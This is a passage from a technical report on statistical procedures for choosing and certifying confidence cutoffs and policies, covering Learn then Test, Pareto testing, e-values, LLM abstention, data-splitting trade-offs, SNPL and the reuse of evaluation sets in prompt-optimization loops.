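Learn then Test checks whether a cutoff's error rate is within a fixed limit, while the chatbot's safety test compares it with the baseline. Suppose 8% of the cases that the chatbot now keeps end with a wrong answer, and the near cutoff would reduce this to 6%. With a limit of 10%, both the baseline and the near cutoff pass, so approval does not show which is better. With a limit of 5%, neither passes, so Learn then Test should reject the near cutoff even though it is an improvement.

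A fixed limit suits a developer who has no system in use yet, or who must satisfy a contract or a regulator. It is a poor substitute for a comparison with the baseline if the limit is only an estimate of the baseline's performance. Cho and colleagues raised this objection to High Confidence Policy Improvement. Learn then Test can still make the comparison if the developer defines the risk as the loss relative to the baseline and sets the limit at zero.

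Data for a fixed limit are often easier to collect. If a developer has a model's answers to 500 questions and knows which are right, they can use those answers to calculate the error rate at every confidence cutoff. The chatbot's developer, by contrast, had to flip a coin for each case.

The natural order is also more useful for testing whether risk is below a limit than for testing whether a cutoff beats the baseline. A stricter confidence cutoff usually leaves fewer wrong answers among those given, so the developer can start with the strictest cutoff, where the risk is likely to be furthest below the limit, and then relax it step by step. In a comparison with the baseline, the smallest change comes first and has the least effect to detect. The guarantee holds even if the risk does not fall steadily, but testing may then stop too early.

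Even the strictest cutoff can fail if it leaves too few answers. With an error limit of 10% and a tolerance of 0.1, the exact binomial test cannot pass a cutoff with fewer than 22 answers, even if all of them are correct. A sequence that started at a cutoff only 15 answers reach would therefore stop at the first test. In an image-classification example with 5,000 test images, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded cutoffs that left fewer than 25 answers.

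They also simulated a risk that was below the limit only in the middle of the range of settings, with 5,000 cases, 1,000 settings and a tolerance of 0.1. At a limit of 0.1, at least two of their three procedures with a guarantee approved no settings. Choosing the largest setting whose measured risk was below the limit produced an answer, but without a guarantee. A fixed sequence that starts at either end of such a range will usually stop immediately. They recommend using several starting points in this situation.

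### Using the tuning set to find good trade-offs

When a system has several cutoffs to set together, the order for testing them isn't obvious. For this case, Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe *split fixed-sequence testing*, which, like the two-stage procedure, uses one part of the data to learn the order and the rest to run the tests. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) refines this method for users who want to keep some risks below their limits while minimizing something else, such as computation.

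1. On the tuning set, estimate every risk and every cost for each setting. Keep only the settings on the *Pareto frontier*, which are those that no other setting beats on all counts.
2. Still on the tuning set, compute a p-value for each remaining setting and sort them from the lowest to the highest. If there are several limits, use the largest of a setting's p-values, because it must meet all of them.
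3. On the test set, run a fixed-sequence test in this order.
4. Among the approved settings, choose the one with the lowest cost.

Near, middle and far would all be on the frontier if the developer wanted both strong evidence and a large gain. Their tuning p-values are about 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12, so the method tests them in that order. Much like CSPI-MT, it starts with the candidate most likely to pass and works towards those with larger gains.

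Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues applied it to BERT, an older language model, on five text-classification tasks. They reduced the model using three cutoffs, which determined which words to drop, which parts of each layer to switch off and how early to stop. This gave 6,480 combinations. The risk was the share of cases that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong, so this was also a comparison with a baseline. It is much easier than the chatbot's comparison because the developer can run both versions on every case.

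With a tolerance of 0.1 and limits on the accuracy loss from 2.5% to 20%, Pareto Testing found the settings that needed the least computation among all methods with a guarantee, at every limit and on all five tasks. In the comparison that Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues show, choosing settings without correcting for the number of tests broke the limit more than 10% of the time. Split fixed-sequence testing kept to the limit but found settings that needed more computation. The researchers explain that ordering by p-value alone ignores how much computation each setting needs, although many settings with similar accuracy need very different amounts. Removing the poor trade-offs first avoids testing settings that nobody would choose, each of which might end the sequence.

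### Stopping or continuing as the data arrive

All the tests so far assume that the developer fixes the number of test cases in advance. If the developer checks the p-value after every hundred cases and stops as soon as it is small enough, a bad cutoff gets many chances to pass. According to King's College London (2025), having to plan every evaluation and the length of the test beforehand limits the use of Learn then Test where each evaluation is expensive or risky.

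Zecchin, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Adaptive Learn-then-Test*, replace p-values with *e-values*. An e-value is a quantity $e$ that is never negative and has an average of at most one when the hypothesis is true:

$$\mathbb{E}[e] \le 1.$$

The e-value of an unsafe setting reaches $1/\gamma$ with probability at most $\gamma$, so at a tolerance of 0.05 the developer can approve a setting whose e-value reaches 20.

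*Conformal Calibration* (2025) explains e-values through gambling. If a roulette wheel is fair, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a player who grows rich has evidence that the wheel is not fair. To test whether a model's error rate is above a limit $\alpha$, the developer starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each answer being right. After $t$ answers, the money is

$$W_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\eta\,(\alpha-L_i)\big),$$

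where $L_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $\eta$ is the size of the bet. With a limit of 10% and a bet of 0.5, each right answer multiplies the money by 1.05 and each wrong one by 0.55. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the developer gains nothing on average. If the error rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 1.025 and the money tends to grow.

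The sequence $W_1, W_2, \dots$ is an *e-process*. If the error rate is above the limit, the chance that the money *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the developer can check after every answer, stop on success, or collect more data after a disappointing start. This flexibility requires stronger evidence. With a bet of 0.5, the money reaches 20 after 62 right answers in a row, whereas a binomial test planned for a fixed number of answers needs 29. A bet of 1 would need only 32, but a single wrong answer would then wipe out 90% of the money.

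Adaptive Learn-then-Test runs in rounds and uses the results so far to choose which settings to evaluate next. It can drop weak settings early and stop once it has approved enough. The developer still has to allow for the number of settings. With three settings and the Bonferroni correction, for example, each would have to reach 60 instead of 20. In tests on choosing decision policies and prompts for language models, Zecchin and colleagues report that it matched the performance of Learn then Test in a fraction of the testing rounds.

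The chatbot's developer already has 1,600 test cases, so stopping early would save little. The method would be more useful if people had to grade each case by hand, or if the developer tested the cutoff on live customers and wanted to end a bad trial quickly.

### Cutoffs for language models

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses fixed-sequence testing to decide when to trust a language model that judges which of two answers is better. The system accepts a judge's verdict if the judge's confidence is at or above a cutoff. Otherwise it passes the case to a stronger and more expensive judge, and if the last judge's confidence is also too low, it gives no verdict. To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues simulated different annotators by showing the judge examples of different people's preferences, then averaged its answers across them.

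The risk is the share of accepted verdicts that disagree with people. Jung and colleagues start at a strict cutoff, such as 0.999, and lower it until the upper confidence bound on the risk exceeds the limit. They use a fixed order because a Bonferroni correction may be too conservative with so many possible cutoffs.

The main experiments used 500 cases with human judgements to set the cutoffs, at a tolerance of 0.1, and were repeated on 1,000 random splits of the data. The target was 90% agreement with people on summaries (the TL;DR dataset) and 85% on chatbot answers (ChatArena). The table shows how often each method reached the target on new cases and what share of cases received a verdict.

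| Method | TL;DR, target reached | TL;DR, cases judged | ChatArena, target reached | ChatArena, cases judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges every case | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4, cutoff set by measured agreement alone | 47.5% | 57.7% | 54.4% | 60.9% |
| Three judges, cutoffs set by fixed-sequence test | 90.8% | 55.7% | 91.0% | 63.2% |

Setting the cutoff where measured agreement just meets the target fails about half the time, as expected if chance errors are equally likely in either direction. The tested cutoffs succeed in almost exactly 90% of runs, the rate the tolerance requires, so they are barely more cautious than necessary. On ChatArena, the average disagreement was 14.2%, just below the 15% limit. The last two rows differ in the judges as well as the test, so the table does not isolate how much the test reduces coverage. These comparisons also exclude runs in which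 no cutoff was approved, which is a real risk with a weak judge. Mistral-7B, the smallest of the three models, gave a verdict on 0.0% of ChatArena cases when it judged alone with a cutoff set by measured agreement.

The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the 500. Jung and colleagues tested this by setting the cutoffs on answers from one group of chatbots and applying them to answers from another. The system still reached its target more than 90% of the time, though it gave slightly fewer verdicts.

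Some later work uses other corrections. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets an uncertainty cutoff above which a model declines to answer. It applies the Bonferroni correction and reports that the risk limit is unattainable if no cutoff passes. With this correction, testing more cutoffs requires more data. For 1,000 cutoffs, a total tolerance of 0.1 and a limit of 10%, an exact binomial test would need 88 error-free answers to approve one cutoff, compared with 22 in a fixed sequence.

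Meeting the risk limit is only useful if the system still answers enough questions. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) compares two signals for deciding when a model should refuse a programming task. At a tolerance of 0.1 and a risk limit of 20%, both signals kept the risk within the limit on a set of Python problems. But the model had to refuse about 30% of the tasks with the paper's own signal, compared with more than 80% with *perplexity*, a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to its own text.

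*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) contrasts Learn then Test, which keeps the risk below the limit with high probability, with *conformal risk control*, which limits the risk only on average. Under an average guarantee, a developer who sets the cutoff once may well exceed the limit, because lower risks for other developers offset the excess. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) sets a confidence cutoff for replacing doubtful details with vaguer statements. It used 30% of the prompts to choose the cutoff, repeated this 100 times for each model and dataset, and found average risks close to the target. Many individual runs could still have been above the target, so this result is weaker evidence about a single deployment than the success rates in *Trust or Escalate*.

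No choice of cutoff can avoid a minimum number of refusals if the model is wrong too often. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that if a model's average risk without refusals is $\mu$, above the limit $\alpha$, then the share of refusals must be at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

For right-or-wrong answers, this is the share of questions a system would refuse if it could recognise its own errors perfectly and refused just enough wrong answers to meet the limit. A model that is wrong 30% of the time must refuse at least 22% of questions to meet a limit of 10%.

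On ChatArena, GPT-4 disagreed with people on about 21.5% of cases, so a perfect confidence measure would let it meet the 15% limit by withholding about 8% of its verdicts. The three-judge system withheld 37%, and GPT-4 alone withheld 39% under the rule without a test. The tested system's disagreement rate was already close to the limit, so most of this gap comes from confidence scores that don't separate right verdicts from wrong ones well, and little of it from the statistical margin.

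## Splitting the data, or choosing and testing on all of it

Every procedure so far has used 400 of the developer's 2,000 cases to choose candidates and the other 1,600 to test them. Moving cases from the tuning set to the test set makes a good cutoff more likely to pass, but makes the developer less likely to pick one. *A parametric distribution for exact post-selection inference with data carving* (2023) describes the same trade-off for researchers who select variables for a regression on one part of their data and test them on the other. The developer can also use all 2,000 cases for both choosing and testing without breaking the guarantee, and this sometimes works better than any split.

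### How the share for tuning changes the result

The company with 20 unrelated chatbots shows the trade-off clearly because its tuning data are noisy. Each chatbot has one new cutoff and 2,000 past cases, whose outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 points. One cutoff improves the average outcome by 0.5 points, and the other 19 have no effect. The developer tests only the cutoff with the highest tuning estimate.

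At a tolerance of 0.05, the smallest true improvement that passes the test 80% of the time is

$$(1.645 + 0.842)\,\frac{10}{\sqrt{n_{\text{test}}}},$$

where 0.842 is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 80% of the time. The table shows how this figure and the developer's chance of success change with the split.

| Share for tuning | Tuning standard error | Improvement that passes 80% of the time | Helpful cutoff ranks first | It passes if tested | Both |
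|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.57 | 12% | 70% | 8% |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.62 | 23% | 64% | 15% |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.72 | 35% | 53% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.79 | 41% | 47% | 19% |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.88 | 46% | 41% | 19% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 1.24 | 56% | 26% | 14% |

Raising the tuning share from 5% to 20% halves the tuning standard error and hardly weakens the test. Raising it from 20% to 50% weakens the test more, but the developer still benefits overall because picking the right cutoff is the harder part of this problem. The success rate is almost the same for any share between 40% and 60%.

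A tuning share of 20% is therefore too small for this company if it can test only one cutoff. But testing more cutoffs helps more than enlarging the tuning set. With the 20% split, testing the ten best-looking cutoffs together succeeded in 24% of runs. A developer who already knows which single cutoff to test should use all the data for the test.

### The splits that researchers use

Researchers have mostly chosen the split by habit. Cho and colleagues took their 20% from *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, and the University of Massachusetts tutorial uses 40%, but neither figure comes from a calculation. *Safety Test* says that the best way to divide the data is still an open question.

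The closest thing to a derived optimum comes from Yin and Small (2026), in *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies*, who call earlier choices ad hoc. They study treatments that may affect many outcomes, such as the effect of second-hand smoke on 76 laboratory measurements in children. The planning sample determines which outcomes to test, and the analysis sample tests them. They have no formula for the best split, so they find it by simulation:

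1. Take real outcomes from untreated people and add invented effects to a random selection of the outcomes.
2. For each possible split from 1% to 99%, run the two-stage procedure and record the share of the invented effects that it finds.
3. Repeat this on many simulated datasets and choose the split with the highest average.

Their recommendation depends on the kind of guarantee. To limit the chance of even one false finding, as the safety test does, they suggest putting about 60% of the data in the analysis sample. That leaves 40% for planning. To limit the average share of false findings among all findings, which is a weaker promise, they suggest about 90% for analysis. (One passage in the paper assigns the 60% and 90% to the planning sample, but this contradicts both the paper's definition and its smoking analysis.)

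The exact share of the data kept for analysis matters little. In a simulation with 1,000 outcomes, 200 matched pairs of people and no hidden bias, any share from 58% to 76% achieved at least 95% of the best result. With 1,000 pairs, the range was 46% to 83%. A developer could run a similar simulation for cutoffs, using plausible guesses about the gains, as long as the test outcomes played no part in choosing the split.

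A much smaller tuning set can be enough when the candidates differ little. *Data-Driven Tuning in Kernel Specification Tests* (2025) uses 15% of the data to tune a test of whether a regression model has the right form. A separate check in the paper kept the test set at 400 cases and cut the tuning set from 400 to 44. The chance of detecting a wrong model usually changed by only a few percentage points, for example from 95.0% to 93.3% in one simulated design. In one exception, it fell from 59.6% with 200 tuning cases to 52.2% with 44.

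These results probably differ from the 20-chatbot example because many settings of such a test work about equally well, so a poor choice makes little difference. In that example, 19 of the 20 choices are useless. Neighbouring cutoffs on one score fall somewhere between these two cases.

### Testing every candidate on all the data

A developer with a fixed list of candidates can skip the tuning set and test the whole list on all 2,000 cases, using the Bonferroni correction. This differs from hypothesis fishing only in using a stricter critical value that accounts for every candidate tested.

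For a short list of cutoffs, correcting for multiple tests raises the improvement needed to pass about as much as splitting the data does. Suppose the developer uses 40% of the data for tuning and tests one cutoff on the rest. To pass half the time, that cutoff needs a true improvement of $1.645/\sqrt{0.6} = 2.12$ standard errors, where the standard error is the one for all the data. If the developer instead tests three cutoffs together on all the data, each needs 2.13. Using half the data for tuning raises the required improvement as much as testing five cutoffs together, and using a fifth raises it less than testing two.

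This approach still works best for the 20 chatbots, even though their list is much longer and has a critical value of 2.81. The helpful cutoff passes in 28% of runs, compared with 19% for the best split with one candidate and 24% for the 20% split with ten candidates. If the helpful cutoff improved the outcome by 1 point, it would pass in 95% of runs, compared with 82% for an even split with one candidate.

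The developer had also listed near, middle and far before any analysis, so the single chatbot hardly needed a tuning set. If the true improvements are half the estimates, a joint test of all three using a sup-t band passes at least one of them 57% of the time on 1,600 cases and 65% of the time on all 2,000.

Yin and Small found the same advantage in simulations with 1,000 outcomes, a tenth of which had real effects. With 200 pairs and no hidden bias, Bonferroni on all the data found 35% of the real effects, and the best split with the same kind of guarantee found 31%. With 1,000 pairs, the figures were 60% and 57%. When they required findings to survive a substantial hidden bias in who received the treatment, the split did about as well as Bonferroni or slightly better. The comparison without hidden bias is the relevant one for the chatbot, because a coin flip assigned its cases.

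The guarantee requires the developer to write the list before seeing the outcomes and to correct for every cutoff on it. If the developer looked at the data, dropped 15 weak cutoffs and then used the critical value for five, the test would pass harmful cutoffs too often. Longer lists also require more test cases, because the critical value rises to 3.29 for 100 candidates and 3.89 for 1,000. To pass half the time, a cutoff on a list of 1,000 needs about 5.6 times as many test cases as one tested alone.

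Splitting does not require a list of candidates. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, traces the method back at least to a 1975 paper by the statistician David Cox and points out that the choice can follow any improvised exploration of the first part of the data. A developer can plot the tuning cases, invent a new risk score and then pick a cutoff on it, even though nobody could list all the candidates that such a search might produce.

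The review also covers *conditional selective inference*, which uses the same data to choose and to test but accounts for how the winner was chosen. The developer would compute the bound from the distribution of the winning estimate, conditional on its having won. This needs a method designed for the particular choice rule, and the developer has no direct control over how much information remains for the test. In some cases almost none remains, and the interval becomes infinitely wide.

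### Choosing so that no single case matters much

*SNPL* instead proposes safe noisy policy learning, which uses all the data both to choose policies and to test them. It adds random noise to the choice so that the choice cannot closely fit chance patterns in the data. The method then needs to correct only for the few policies it tests, plus a small extra amount for choosing them with the same data.

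Dwork, Feldman and colleagues adapted the idea for reusing test data in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. It comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics while revealing very little about any one person. If an analysis reveals little about any single case, an analyst who sees only its results can't fit later choices closely to the noise in the data.

Their main application is the *reusable holdout*, a test set that an analyst can consult only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst develops a claim on the training data and submits it. If the claim has not overfitted the training data, Thresholdout confirms this and reveals nothing more. Otherwise it returns an estimate of the true value. Confirming a claim makes the holdout set only slightly less useful, so Thresholdout can confirm a very large number of them.

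#### The definition of stability

The method needs a random choice procedure $\mathcal{A}$ that is *$\epsilon$-stable*. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one case, and any set $E$ of possible choices,

$$\Pr\big(\mathcal{A}(D)\in E\big) \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr\big(\mathcal{A}(D')\in E\big).$$

The only randomness in these probabilities is the noise that the procedure adds. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0022, replacing one case can multiply the probability of any choice by at most 1.0022.

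Picking the cutoff with the highest estimate is not stable in this sense. If the middle and far cutoffs have nearly equal estimates, replacing one case can change the choice from certainly middle to certainly far. Choosing at random without looking at the data is perfectly stable but useless for finding good cutoffs. The more noise a procedure uses, the closer it comes to choosing at random.

#### The reduced tolerance

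Stability limits how much more often an error occurs when the developer chooses and tests on the same data than when the test uses fresh data. For any small $\delta$,

$$\Pr(\text{error on the same data}) \;\le\; e^{I}\,\Pr(\text{error on fresh data}) + \delta,$$

$$I = \frac{n\epsilon^2}{2} + \epsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(2/\delta)}{2}}.$$

If the developer tests at a reduced tolerance $\gamma'$, the probability of an error on fresh data is at most $\gamma'$. The right-hand side of the first line must not exceed the original tolerance $\gamma$, which gives

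$$\gamma' = (\gamma-\delta)\,e^{-I}.$$

*SNPL* sets $\epsilon = \nu/\sqrt{n}$, where $\nu$ is a noise constant that the developer chooses. (The paper calls this constant $\gamma$, but this report uses $\gamma$ for the error tolerance.) $I$ then no longer depends on the number of cases. A smaller $\nu$ means more noise in the choice and a smaller correction to the test.

The experiments in the paper use $\nu = 0.1$ and a tolerance of 0.10, for which the best value of $\delta$ is about 0.0013. Choosing and testing on the same data then multiplies the probability of an error by at most 1.22 and adds at most $\delta$, so the tolerance is reduced to 0.081. For the chatbot, the tolerance would fall from 0.05 to 0.040, which raises the critical value for one cutoff from 1.645 to 1.75. With $\nu = 0.5$, a tolerance of 0.10 would fall to about 0.035.

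#### The noisy screening

The stable choice works through the list of policies one at a time:

1. Before starting, draw one random number and use it as the threshold in place of zero.
2. For each policy, compute a lower bound at the reduced tolerance. If several outcomes matter, use the lowest of the policy's bounds.
3. Add fresh random noise to this bound. If the result is above the threshold, admit the policy.
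4. Stop after admitting $m$ policies, or at the end of the list.
5. Compute simultaneous lower bounds for the admitted policies on the same data, without noise and at the reduced tolerance.
6. Among the policies whose bounds are all above zero, adopt the one with the highest estimated gain. If there are none, keep the baseline.

The noise in step 3 follows a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its average size is $4Bm/\epsilon$, where $B$ is the most that one case can change a lower bound. The noise in the threshold is half as large. The paper's experiments allow up to ten admitted policies.

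These formulas imply a lot of noise. For outcomes between 0 and 1 and treatments assigned by coin flip, the paper's value of $B$ for its exact bounds is about $8/n$. With $m = 10$ and $\nu = 0.1$, the average size of the noise is about $3{,}200/\sqrt{n}$, or 29 with 12,000 cases. No policy can improve such an outcome by more than 1, so the noise hides nearly all the differences between policies.

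The paper correctly states that the noise shrinks towards zero as the data grow, but by this formula it would take about 100 billion cases to reduce it to 0.01. Even if the method admitted only one cutoff, the noise for the chatbot, whose outcomes range from 0 to 10, would average about 72 points, compared with estimated gains of 0.30 to 0.55 points.

The guarantee still holds, because a nearly random choice is very stable. But if the program used the formulas as printed, SNPL chose about ten policies almost at random and tested them on all the data. Its success would then depend on how many policies on the list were good enough to pass.

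### The evidence for SNPL

*SNPL* tests the method on a large consumer technology company's text-message data, with the limits on retention and cost mentioned earlier. The list contained 2,949 policies. The company had about 1.2 million records but used most of them to construct the policies, leaving about 13,000 for choosing and testing. So even this method relied on an earlier split.

The paper compares SNPL with a Bonferroni correction over the whole list and with three splits, which used 25%, 50% or 75% of the data for choosing. Each comparison drew 300 samples with replacement from the 13,000 records. With bounds that are valid at any sample size, SNPL passed a policy in 99.3% of runs at 12,000 cases, while the other methods each passed one in at most 34%. SNPL's average gain was 150% higher than the best alternative's.

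SNPL's advantage was smaller with approximate normal bounds. At 1,000 cases, its pass rate was about 0.3 higher than the best alternative's, a relative increase of 50%. By 4,000 cases, Bonferroni had the larger average gain.

The paper also reports a simulation in which SNPL did badly. The candidates were cutoffs on five different scores, which are closer to the chatbot's problem than the text-message policies are. The signal-to-noise ratios were much higher than in the text-message data, and each run had 1,000 cases. The table gives the results for the longest and shortest lists.

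| Method | Pass rate, 2,500 cutoffs | Average gain | Pass rate, 500 cutoffs | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% for choosing | 51% | 0.051 | 47% | 0.046 |
| 50% for choosing | 40% | 0.040 | 40% | 0.038 |
| 75% for choosing | 21% | 0.018 | 21% | 0.017 |
| Bonferroni | 54% | 0.036 | 63% | 0.050 |
| SNPL | 20% | 0.024 | 19% | 0.021 |

Among the splits, the one that used the smallest share of the data for choosing worked best on both lists. Bonferroni passed a policy most often, but the 25% split achieved a larger average gain on the longer list. A sup-t band might have done better than Bonferroni. With 2,500 cutoffs, two outcomes and a tolerance of 0.10, Bonferroni's critical value is about 4.1, which is what it would be if all the estimates were unrelated, but the 500 cutoffs for each score are closely related.

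*SNPL* attributes the difference between the two experiments to the signal-to-noise ratio, since the method is meant for long lists and weak signals. Nearly random screening could also explain the difference. The company had already used a million records to build the list of policies in the text-message data, so ten picked almost at random may include a good one. In the simulation, ten picked that way may often include none. The paper does not compare SNPL with a purely random choice of ten policies, a comparison that would show whether its screening helps.

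#### Errors in the split tests

The error rate of up to 44% mentioned earlier comes from splits with approximate bounds and 500 cases or fewer, and it counts only adopted policies. At 44%, the error rate over all runs would exceed the tolerance of 0.10 only if the method adopted a policy in more than about 23% of runs.

The highest rate came from the split that used 75% of the data to choose which thresholds to test. With 500 cases, this leaves only 125 for the test, so the normal approximation may well have failed too. Above 500 cases, the splits' error rates were below 10% even by this stricter measure. SNPL and Bonferroni made no errors in the text-message experiments.

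#### The missing comparison

The split methods in these experiments tested only one policy, which they chose using a version of HCPI's rule. The paper's exact bounds suggest that this choice was their main weakness. The table compares the main part of each method's margin on the text-message data, in standard errors for the full dataset.

| Method | Policies tested | Share of data in the test | Margin |
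|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2,949 | 100% | 4.8 |
| SNPL | up to 10 | 100% | 3.4 |
| Split with 25% for choosing | 1 | 75% | 3.0 |

SNPL's margin is about 28% smaller than Bonferroni's, which helps explain why it passed policies more often. But the split that uses 25% of the data for choosing has an even smaller margin, and it still passed a policy in at most 34% of runs at 12,000 cases. That split must have tested many policies that had little chance of passing. *SNPL* illustrates this with one run in which the policy chosen on half the data looked safe on that half but failed on the other.

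CSPI-MT addresses this weakness by sending several candidates to the test, but the paper's experiments did not include it. They show that SNPL can beat a split that tests one candidate when signals are weak, but not whether it can beat one that tests several.

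## Reusing an evaluation set and reporting the gain

The procedures so far end with one decision, but developers usually go on to make more. After adopting the near cutoff, the chatbot's developer may want to try a lower cutoff next month and a new risk score after that. Collecting 1,600 fresh cases for every round takes time, so many developers would reuse the old ones. This is a problem because later candidates may depend on the test cases, and the current cutoff's score may be partly due to luck on those cases.

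### Two effects of a second round

The safety test requires a candidate chosen independently of the test cases. Suppose the developer considers a separate cutoff for customers in each of ten languages. None of the ten changes has any effect, and their estimates are equally noisy. The developer keeps the changes with a positive estimate on the test set, then tests the combination on the same cases at a tolerance of 0.05. The combination would pass about 55% of the time, because it includes only changes whose estimates were positive by chance.

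A Bonferroni correction for all eleven tests would lower this to about 11%, still twice the tolerance. That correction doesn't account for how the developer chose the eleventh test, which was to use the first ten results to pick the combination with the highest total estimate out of 1,023. Correcting for all 1,023 combinations would require a critical value of about 3.90 instead of 1.645.

The other effect concerns the cutoff in force. A new candidate's measured gain is its own estimate minus that of the cutoff it would replace, so

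$$\text{error of the measured gain} = \text{error of the candidate} - \text{error of the cutoff in force}.$$

If luck raised the adopted cutoff's estimate by 0.1 points, every later candidate with unrelated noise starts 0.1 points behind on the same cases. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. It makes harmful changes harder to adopt, but it can also keep a lucky choice in place when a better one is available.

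With cutoffs on one score, the direction of the change matters. If the developer has adopted near and tests middle against it, both hand over the top 10% of cases, so any luck in near's results on those cases cancels out. But suppose the developer adopted middle because handing over the next 30% of cases seemed to add 0.20 points, when it really subtracts 0.10. Returning to near would gain 0.10 points, but on the old cases it looks like a loss of 0.20, however often the developer repeats the test.

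### Discarding or keeping the old test data

Thomas and colleagues faced this choice when they extended High Confidence Policy Improvement to run repeatedly. Their algorithm, Daedalus, keeps a list of policies that have passed, starting with the initial one, and repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy on the list that is expected to do best, and record a batch of new data. Add a fifth of it to the tuning set and the rest to the test set.
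2. Choose a candidate on the tuning set and test it on the test set.
3. If the candidate passes and is predicted to do better than every policy on the list, add it to the list and empty the test set.

A second version, Daedalus2, never empties the test set, so it loses the independence that the guarantee needs. The old test data determined which policy ran next, that policy produced new tuning data, and those data helped to choose the next candidate, which is then tested on the same old test data. Even with an exact bound, Daedalus2 is strictly safe only until the first change of policy.

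Thomas and colleagues still recommend Daedalus2. They argue that reusing old test data does little to bias the choice towards a policy that will score well on those data, whereas a test set that keeps growing is a large advantage. They expected the excess caution of their concentration inequality to far outweigh the error from reuse. Their argument is weaker for a developer who uses the normal bound, which has little excess caution. It also depends on old results influencing the next choice only indirectly, unlike in the example with ten languages.

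In experiments, Daedalus2 wrongly declared a policy safe in fewer than 0.6% of cases on the Mountain Car task and never on the other two tasks, where the allowed rate was 5% throughout. However, the marketing results average only ten runs of each method. Errors were also defined as falling below a fixed estimate of the *initial* policy's performance, so once the system has improved a lot, it can adopt a policy worse than the last one without this counting as an error.

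In the chatbot example, testing every candidate on all the data works much better than discarding data after each round. If the developer divided the 1,600 test cases into five blocks and used a new block in each of five rounds, near would pass on its block of 320 cases only 52% of the time, assuming its true improvement were 0.30 points. If the developer instead listed five candidates in advance and tested each on all 1,600 cases at a tolerance of 0.01, near would pass 93% of the time. The guarantee still holds because no test result influences the list.

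The guarantee for Daedalus limits the error probability to $\delta$ per round. The paper also prints a limit for $k$ rounds together, $\min\{1, 2\delta\}$, which is correct only for two rounds. The union bound gives

$$\min\{1,\,k\delta\}.$$

At a tolerance of 0.05 per round, the chance of at least one false pass in ten rounds is at most 50%. It would be 40% if the errors were independent and every candidate fell just short of the baseline. A developer who wants to keep that chance within 5% over all ten rounds has to test each round at 0.005.

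### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang provide the most detailed evidence on reuse. Their loops start with a one-sentence instruction. In each round, a model sees four of its mistakes and writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores these on the same small set of questions in every round. *Greedy acceptance* keeps the best version whenever it scores higher than the current instruction.

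Their first runs used few random seeds and took the example mistakes from the selection questions themselves, so a larger selection set also gave the model more information. Before the main study, they committed to a new design in a written plan. It drew the mistakes from a separate pool of 256 questions, so that the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. They tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 model on up to three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving the GSM8K mathematics problems. Each setup ran for 20 rounds with eight seeds. They measured the real accuracy on a further 600 questions that the loop never used.

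The table shows the results of greedy acceptance in percentage points. The gap is the final score on the selection questions minus the real accuracy.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Gap, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Gap, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
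| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four setups and just missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). On that task, the score with 16 questions rose by 12.5 points over the run while the real accuracy fell slightly, so a developer who saw only the loop's own record would have reported a clear success.

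Measuring more accurately with a larger set did not always produce a better instruction. On TREC, the larger set raised the real gain by 10.5 points for the small model and 6.4 for the large one. On GSM8K, the difference was 1.6 points, which could easily be chance. It was probably small because the model found few rewrites that helped.

#### How the luck accumulates

With 16 questions, the excess in the current instruction's score, relative to the starting instruction's, grew quickly and then levelled off. It averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10, and 13.6 after that. Changes accepted later in a run overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 under a model that assumes fresh questions each time. This fits lock-in, because once an instruction has scored well by luck, later changes are less likely to beat it by luck, but Hu and Tang did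 not isolate the cause.

The slowdown is also partly real. In earlier runs that scored every rewrite on the 600 questions, the share of rewrites with a positive measured effect fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in the second half, and the share with a real gain of more than 1.8 points fell from 32% to 2.3%. Most of the late rejections were therefore correct or gave up only a small gain.

Drawing new questions in each round removes the carried-over luck, but it did not help in the one setup tested. The loop accepted twice as many changes, and its real gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when it reused the questions. This is weak evidence because the test had only three seeds and fewer valid rewrites per round. The gain was probably smaller because greedy acceptance has no margin for noise, so fresh questions give every harmful rewrite a new chance to be accepted by luck.

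#### Stricter rules for accepting changes

The study also compared greedy acceptance with more careful rules. As described earlier, shrinking the estimates with a prior from pilot runs did not improve complete runs. Another rule, *select-then-confirm*, chooses the best rewrite on one half of the questions and accepts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half. With 16 questions, its runs ended on average 1.6 points below those using greedy acceptance, a difference that could be due to chance.

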